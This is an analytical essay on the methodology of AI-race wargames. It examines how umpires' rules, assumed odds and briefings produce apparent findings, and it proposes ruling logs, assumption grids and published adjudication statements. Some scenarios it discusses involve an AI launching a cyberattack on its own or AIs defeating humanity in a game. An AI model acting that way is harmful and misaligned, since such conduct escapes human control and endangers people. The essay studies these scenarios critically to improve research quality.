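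Fairly loyal teams could produce the same result. If each of four parties has an 80 per cent chance of complying, all four will comply only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The check also gives the idea of cheating to teams that might not have thought of it. The rule is reasonable because real treaties give governments chances to cheat in secret, but the frequency of cheating depends heavily on how often the facilitator asks and how much verification the parties had time to set up.

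The facilitators found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because teams build armies in public but can often build cyber power in private. The difference might disappear in a game where everyone saw every action.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Some players did agree to pause before anyone had built such a system, and those games often ended better.

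Once a team could deploy its AI, the rules gave it little reason to wait. Several teams often reached the top of the tree on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for the safety of its AI, and a single unsafe system meant a bad ending for everybody. Suppose three teams are ready and each has an 80 per cent chance of a safe AI. The chance that all three are safe is 51 per cent (0.8³). If one team delays to work on safety and raises its own chance to 95 per cent, the combined chance rises only to 61 per cent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8), and that team may miss its chance to win. Even when an agreement had held and the players had verified the AI very carefully, facilitators typically still rolled for safety.

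All this evidence is fairly loose. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most of the patterns with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The core rules didn't change much over the period, so nobody can compare games that had these victory conditions with games that didn't.

### Assumptions that return as findings

In some cases a rule leads much more directly to a result. When the American government team in Intelligence Rising tried to nationalise an AI company, the facilitators required extra checks. One represented opposition in Congress, and another, a contest of soft power, represented the company's legal challenge. The facilitators then listed as a recurring pattern of play that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China.

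Suppose any order to nationalise a company has a 70 per cent chance of success, but an American order must also pass a check at even odds. If China and the United States each try ten times, China takes over seven companies on average and the United States 3.5. The same pattern would appear if the players chose their actions at random. The finding is circular because it reproduces an assumption already written into the rules.

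A circular finding can influence advice. The facilitators recommend that governments explore nationalisation early, and add that it will be harder in the United States and may require emergency powers or a new federal law. The 43 games are not evidence that it will be harder there, although the facilitators may well be right, since Congress and the courts constrain American presidents. A constitutional lawyer could answer the question better than more games could.

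The finding that companies outpace governments is partly circular, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. In most games, companies did both. The government players could have acted early but mostly didn't, so their choices also contributed to the result. Finding out how much would require running a version in which governments start with an advantage.

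Umpires can also persuade themselves. The facilitators say that running the games greatly increased their concern about a war over AI. Some of that may be a real lesson from players who surprised them, but they had also spent almost 200 hours watching the consequences of their own rules. Axios then reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Each repetition made the claim sound better supported, although nobody had tested the rules behind it.

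### Whom the players blame

RAND's Robot Insurgency has no umpire, but it shows how much can depend on a fact that an umpire would have to supply, in this case who launched a cyberattack. Smith and colleagues ran the game four times in 2025 with 50 participants, about a third of them current or former government officials or staff. In the first turn, nobody knew who was behind the attack.

Participants preferred a different response for each suspect:

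| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI acting alone | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week. But participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

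In an umpired game, a roll to decide whom the victim blames could therefore move the players from preparing for war to seeking a partnership, even if the AI and the damage stayed the same. The four runs are fairly good evidence for this, because participants considered different culprits for the same attack. They are weaker evidence about what would happen next, because participants only recommended responses and there was no Chinese team that could refuse to cooperate. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

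### What each government wants

A game's organisers also decide what the governments care about. In two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, they gave the same concern to different governments, and the results were opposite.

In one session, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other session, the Chinese government was worried and competent, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

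China had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. When the United States proposes a pause, it is giving up a race it would probably win, so China gains from almost any deal that offers it a share of the benefits. China has nothing comparable to offer if the United States isn't afraid of its own AI. The small model leaves out this difference in bargaining power entirely. The follower may prefer a deal by a wide margin and still not get one, because the leader has to want it too.

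One session of each kind isn't enough to show that the change in aims changed the ending. The AI player in the second session drew the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, so another draw might have led to a different ending. Play also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and one of the organisers thought China could have acted more aggressively. But the way the talks failed makes the government's aims a plausible cause. An organiser who briefs the American team to ignore the risk of losing control has probably ruled out a treaty before play starts.

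### An experiment with cyber weapons

The closest experimental evidence comes from a game about nuclear crises, not AGI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how cyber capabilities affect decisions about nuclear weapons, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of an invented country. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour had claimed a disputed region and stirred up an uprising there. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

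Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of 16 actions. No umpire ruled on the plans and no opponent replied to them, so the researchers could compare the plans directly.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups that differed only in two handouts. One told the team whether it could hack into the neighbour's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch, with "a high probability of success". The other told the team whether the neighbour could do the same to it.

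| What the handouts gave the team | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the cyber weapon used them in the second. The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams, and the exact percentages would probably change if the game were repeated. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with the cyber weapon but no weakness used the weapon, as did 92 per cent of those with both. Many combined it with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

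Fear did not make vulnerable teams strike first, though the researchers had considered that possibility. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent said in the first scenario that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. The weakness caused a different danger, because some teams responded by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch decision.

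This result fits poorly with the small model, in which a follower may strike either because it fears the leader or because it expects the strike to work. Players responded much more to a strike's chance of success than to the threat from the leader. The comparison is imperfect because a team whose own launch system might fail is also less able to attack. Still, an umpire who wants to know why followers keep attacking should check the odds of success assigned to attacks before concluding that followers feared the leader's AI.

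Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon extreme. They thought it unlikely to exist unless a country had built a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Schneider (2026) later argued that a network's structure determines whether cyber operations against it are feasible and effective. An umpire who writes "high probability of success" on a card without describing the target's network therefore leaves out what that probability depends on.

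A smaller experiment found less effect from information about AI itself. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience faced a nuclear rival whose moves followed a script. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the other did not. The two groups chose similarly forceful responses to the initial crisis and saw similar risks of nuclear escalation later. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the group that didn't know about its AI responded more aggressively, though without using nuclear weapons.

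With only 29 players, these games could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not whether that AI would prove decisive. But they are evidence against assuming that any uncertainty about a rival's AI will push a crisis towards nuclear war.

### Beliefs, instructions or real incentives

Players also bring their own assumptions to the game. In the second nuclear scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway, and many relied on it heavily. An AGI team whose briefing doesn't mention hacking will probably also assume that its AI can hack.

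Similarly, in Intelligence Rising, players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together around the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and no rule required them to work together. But 28 of the 43 games took place in Britain or the United States and none in China, so the pattern mostly reflects how Western players imagine Chinese politics.

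Prior beliefs are a poor explanation for why no player delayed deployment. If players had simply acted on their own opinions, somebody would surely have waited. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI, and in at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The players' roles may have outweighed those opinions. A player asked to represent Microsoft may race because that seems to be what a technology company does, whatever the victory conditions reward. The two AI Futures sessions fit this explanation, and so do League and Dawson's simulations, in which AI players avoided war until one side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Neither comparison is large enough to separate the effect of a role from other differences between runs.

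The games may also be realistic, with real leaders facing the same incentives as the players. Companies gain from being first, a government may well see a rival's AGI as a threat to its survival, and treaties about software are hard to verify. A designer who knows this will write rules that reward a lead and make cheating possible, and players will then race and cheat. In that case the behaviour is realistic, but the evidence that it is realistic is whatever convinced the designer, and playing the game more often doesn't add to that evidence.

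This explanation fits some of the patterns better than others. Followers might attack under many rules, as long as they believed that the leader's AI would be decisive and that an attack could stop it. Players would also be tempted to cheat on a treaty under most versions of the game. Their refusal to delay deployment is harder to generalize to the real world, because teams often faced that choice on the last turn. A real company that waits six months may lose customers or its lead, but it can still deploy afterwards.

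## Testing the assumptions and reporting the rulings

When followers keep attacking in an AGI wargame, the designer needs to know whether this is because of the players or the rules. Most of the work to find out is best done before play, because unwritten assumptions are very hard to spot afterwards.

### Listing the assumptions

The best public example of a list of assumptions comes from a game without AGI. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, CSIS, January 2023) reports on a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. It includes a table of nearly 30 major assumptions, such as whether Japan lets American aircraft use its bases and how well ships can shoot down missiles. The table gives the value judged most likely for each assumption and an alternative for most of them.

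For ship defences, the designers started with a 70 per cent chance that one interceptor stops an incoming missile, which they considered optimistic. After allowing for other defences and for failures on both sides, they estimated that about 7 per cent of supersonic missiles would hit. But in real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 per cent, so they also tested a version in which 25 per cent hit. An AGI designer can do the same with the 40 per cent chance of finding a software flaw, by naming the evidence behind it and printing a second figure that a sceptic would accept.

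Designers can't test every combination of assumptions. With two possible values for each of 25 assumptions, Cancian and colleagues counted about 33.5 million versions of their game (2²⁵), so they picked assumptions that were both uncertain and likely to change the result. They noticed one of these only after several games had shown how much depended on whether a particular American missile could hit moving ships.

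They made cyberattacks moderately effective in every game because they lacked historical evidence. American hackers could, for instance, cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce landing capacity by 20 per cent for one turn. Fixing the effect is defensible in a war of ships and aircraft, but in an AGI game it should be one of the first assumptions to vary.

### Letting an outsider attack the list

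Somebody who didn't write the rules should then try to break them. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) recommends an independent review board with the power to reject assumptions. The paper came from a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, and half the group spent the meeting working out how someone could build a game to deceive its sponsor. Their methods included choosing a number of turns that doesn't suit the question and putting advocates of the idea under test among the umpires, both of which the designer of an AGI wargame can easily do by accident.

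The group also borrowed three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and they work in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. AGI games always meet the last condition and often the first. This is a reason to have the review, but it isn't evidence that anyone is cheating.

The group's advice to keep a game as close as possible to its sponsors' preconceptions suits AGI games badly. The advice is meant to make sponsors more willing to accept the results, and it cautions against letting those preconceptions drive the design. But if a sponsor is sure that superintelligence will arrive within a year of automated coding, the game ought to test that belief. A sceptic makes a better reviewer, and the designer can give that person the capability cards and the rules for pace, then ask which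 three figures they would change and to what.

### Checking that every path is open

Before play, the designer should also show that racing, striking and negotiating can each succeed under the rules. Otherwise, an organiser can steer players into a choice and then report that they chose it. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a paper from CNA and the US Naval War College, describes the same fault in games with a preordained outcome, which often break down as soon as somebody plays to win. Epstein proposes a similar check for tests of AI systems, in which the tester shows before any run that the AI could have behaved differently.

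The designer can start by writing out the shortest series of orders that would make each path work and multiplying the orders' chances of success. Negotiation is the easiest path to make unworkable by mistake. In the earlier example, a treaty among four fairly loyal parties survived one secret check 41 per cent of the time. If the umpire checks every turn, the treaty survives three turns only 7 per cent of the time (0.41³), so the rules permit a treaty that no sensible team should sign. If inspections raise each party's chance of complying to 95 per cent, the treaty survives three turns 54 per cent of the time.

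Tests of a strike should cover its effect as well as its odds of success. An attack that sets the leader back 0.6 months barely narrows a 21-month gap, even if it always succeeds. A follower with a research speed multiplier of 3 can't catch a leader with a multiplier of 10 through its own research, so racing is viable only if the follower has a real chance of stealing the leader's AI, or if that AI may turn out not to be decisive.

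Some paths may be better than others. A designer who believes that no treaty on AI would hold may write rules that reflect this belief, but should state the belief in print and can't then report the absence of treaties as a finding.

After the arithmetic, a few colleagues should play each path through, with one team under orders to follow it and the rest trying to win. Playtests also expose clues that the umpire gives away. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computerised training game with his radars off. The computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second ones when missiles were on their way, so he waited for the switch before turning the radars on. An umpire who shortens turns as AI research speeds up gives the Chinese team a similar clue about American progress. The umpire can avoid this by announcing the length of every turn before play.

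### The ruling log

Somebody should record every ruling as the umpire makes it, because umpires in AGI wargames will constantly have to let things happen without working out whether they could. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College calls such rulings "hand waves" and warns about them in an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*. He accepts them in games about capabilities that don't exist yet, provided the umpires keep track of what they assumed.

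This is an invented entry:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Turn 3, American team: stop the cooling at the Chinese data centre for a month |
| Odds of success | 30% |
| Reason | The AI has a working flaw, but the Chinese team disconnected the controls in turn 1 |
| Confidence | Low; anything from 15% to 50% would be reasonable |
| Who ruled | The umpire, after asking a data centre engineer |
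| Roll | 41 on percentage dice, so the attack fails |
| New fact | The AI is in the site's office network and has not reached the cooling controls |

Later readers can use the confidence line to see which results depended on judgement. A roll of 41 fails at 30 per cent but would have succeeded at 50. With this range, the umpire's choice of odds decides the result for 35 rolls in every 100.

The log should also include things that don't look like rulings, such as orders the umpire refused and jumps in time, which are especially easy to miss. Rubel points out that when organisers run short of time and skip ahead, they make all the decisions the players would have made in between, and that reports hardly ever mention it. Skipping three months at a multiplier of 10 gives the leader 30 months of ordinary progress that nobody could respond to.

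An umpire with a minute per order can't write all this down, but can say the odds and the reason aloud, out of the players' hearing, and should let a notetaker fill in the rest. The log should let a stranger reconstruct the game. Epstein refused to analyse the exercise on the Hugging Face break-in until a program had recovered every player's resources on every turn from the logs alone. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest keeping the data in an outside archive that records any later changes, which would stop an umpire from tidying up the reasons once the ending is known.

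### Letting people contest the rulings

As soon as play ends, and before anyone sees the log, each player should write down why they made their main decisions. Weuve and colleagues cite Downes-Martin's estimate that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone collects it at once. Players who have just learned from the log that the American AI was much weaker than it seemed will also remember being more doubtful than they were.

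The umpire then shows players the log and the AI's true profile, and they mark the rulings they dispute. Some will object only because they lost, but complaints deserve an answer because they can expose outdated figures, and figures about AI can go out of date within months. Rubel gives a good example from a game for students at the war college, in which the officers commanding aircraft kept objecting to the results of a computer simulation. The staff eventually found that the program gave the aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. That figure dated from before night-vision goggles and infrared imaging, and it had not been changed during years of updates to the rest of the program.

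Outsiders with no stake in who won can check a sample of rulings. They should see the order, the arguments and the state of the game, but not the umpire's odds or the result. They then set their own odds, which the organisers apply to the original dice rolls to count how many results would change. Epstein has planned such a check on 40 rulings but hasn't run it. If the outsiders' odds would reverse six results in 40, the organisers can report that and name any conclusion that depended on those six, without deciding who was right.

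### Ruling again on a log or playing again

Having a second umpire rule on a finished game measures how many individual results would change, but not how the rest of the game would have changed in response. Suppose a log contains 60 rulings, and the American attack in turn two succeeded. A second umpire gives the attack lower odds, so the same roll now fails. That counts as one changed result in 60. But the log still contains the Chinese team's retaliation in turn three, for damage that never happened under the second umpire. In a live game, the retaliation would not have happened either, and the war that followed might not have.

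Epstein ruled again on logged actions because players who can react to a new result give different orders, and by turn five nobody can separate the umpire's influence from its consequences. The method therefore shows how much rulings depend on the umpire, but not how much the game's endings do.

To find out how the choice of umpire affects a game's ending, organisers have to run whole games. They need several under each umpire, because two groups would play differently even under the same one, and they can then compare how often each ending occurs. This is expensive with human players but fairly cheap with AI players, and organisers can restart an AI-played game from turn two as often as they like. However, the results then show how AI players respond rather than how people do.

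### Varying one assumption at a time

CSIS ran its Taiwan game 24 times. Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022) mentions 22, but it appeared in August, before the project had finished. Three games used the most likely value of every assumption, and the other 21 used at least one alternative. Most of those 21 changed several assumptions together, and Cancian and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation.

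A designer who wants to claim that stronger cyber weapons make followers strike has to change only those weapons between versions of the game. The players will still differ, because new players bring new ideas and returning players have learned from earlier games. Assigning groups to versions at random, as Schneider and colleagues did in their nuclear experiment, at least makes it less likely that the boldest players all end up in one version.

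Changing one assumption at a time can still miss an effect that needs two changes at once. A small plan with two growth rates and two levels of cyber effect avoids this. The growth rates could be the slow and fast versions described earlier, in which the leader's multiplier reaches 6 or 48 by the end of a year. The chance that a strike stops the leader's AI could be 30 or 80 per cent. Suppose the leader's AI has a 10 per cent chance of proving decisive under slow growth and 80 per cent under fast growth, and a deal has an even chance of holding. The small model of the follower's choice then predicts:

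| | Weak cyber effect (30%) | Strong cyber effect (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | Race | Race |
| Fast growth | Deal | Strike |

A designer who started with slow growth and weak cyber weapons, and changed only one of these assumptions at a time, would see followers race or negotiate but never strike. Followers strike only when both change. Even then, a strike beats a deal in the model by only 0.54 to 0.50, so real groups might well split between the two.

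CSIS has used a grid in a similar way. It ran 26 games for *Lights Out?*, its 2025 study of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Most of the games used a grid, reproduced in The Republic of Agora (2025), in which one axis sets how far China escalates and the other sets how far Taiwan and the United States do.

With four groups in each square, the AGI plan needs 16 runs. If all four groups with fast growth and strong cyber weapons strike, and none of the four with fast growth and weak ones do, the difference in cyber weapons is a good explanation. If that difference had no effect, chance would divide four strikes that way only once in 70 times. But if three of the groups with strong weapons strike and one of those with weak weapons does, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time. The plan can therefore detect a nearly complete switch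 in behaviour but will miss anything subtler. It also can't show which of the four squares is closest to the real world.

### The arithmetic of few runs

If no run of a game ends in a deal, deals may be impossible under its rules or merely uncommon. The highest plausible rate of deals is the one at which there is a 5 per cent chance that no run ends in a deal. To find that rate, p, the analyst solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of runs.

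| Runs without a deal | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 43 | 7% |

After four runs without a deal, deals might still be the usual ending. For more than about ten runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

No team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over safety, so the limit is 7 per cent of games. Counting only the 17 games with a written record raises it to 16 per cent.

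A single run of a wargame can mislead. In one of CSIS's Taiwan games, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading and lost the whole invasion fleet in one turn. Other Chinese strategies did much better. Anyone who had seen only that game would have thought Taiwan was safe.

Even these limits understate the uncertainty, because the formula treats each run as an independent sample, while runs by the same designers share all of those designers' assumptions. If half of all competent designers would write rules under which no deal ever holds, and the other half would write rules under which deals end half the games, the average rate is 25 per cent. A designer from the first group could run the game 43 or 4,300 times without seeing a deal, and would conclude that the rate is close to zero. More runs make the estimate more precise only for that designer's rules. Even CSIS's open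 project has this weakness, since its umpires included Heginbotham, one of its designers, according to Army Times.

Similar players cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose 40 runs come from eight professional communities, five runs from each, and results within a community have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per community and r is the correlation. Here the divisor is 3, so the 40 runs are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 7 to 20 per cent.

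The true rate here is how often an outcome occurs in the game. CSIS later ran 15 games about nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, which produced eight cases of nuclear use. Its report, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), warns against inferring a probability of nuclear use from these games. Games that fully represented political leaders might have produced a different frequency.

### A statement to publish with the game

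Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes results graded by an AI judge should add an "adjudication statement", a paragraph on how the judge ruled and how far each claim depends on its rulings. The statement includes the method, exactly which judge was used, the size of any human check, how often the judge reverses itself, and the number of rulings behind each headline conclusion. The report of an AGI wargame should include one whether the umpire is a person or a program, and should also state what the designer assumed about the AI.

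Counting the rulings takes the most work. For each conclusion, the analyst goes through the log and lists every ruling that, if reversed, could have changed the conclusion. Epstein's experiment suggests that a conclusion based on a handful of rulings might change if the same judge made those rulings a second time.

For the 16-run plan, with invented results, the statement might read:

> At the start, the leading AI has a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a given program and speeds up AI research threefold. Depending on the version, the speed-up after a year is sixfold or 48-fold, and a strike on the AI has a 30 or 80 per cent chance of success. These figures are the designers' estimates, and the capability cards are in the appendix. Two umpires, one of them a designer, adjusted written odds and rolled dice in private, while a panel of four ruled on acts of war. There were 16 runs, four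 of each version, with 96 players, most of whom work in AI policy. An outsider checked 40 of the 960 rulings without seeing the results and would have reversed five. The conclusion that strong cyber weapons led followers to strike under fast growth is based on 31 rulings in eight runs, and the conclusion that treaties collapsed is based on six rulings in three runs. The designers assumed that inspectors could detect secret training and did not test this.

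A reader can see at once that the claim about treaties is weak and which assumption to challenge first. If an AI judge made any of the rulings, the statement should also give the exact model version, its settings, and the share of results that changed when it ruled a second time. The organisers should also say who funded the game, as CSIS does on the page for its Taiwan report.

If the organisers skipped a check, they should write "none" instead of dropping the line. Epstein's statement records that no human had audited the rulings and that nobody had noted the exact versions of the AI judges.
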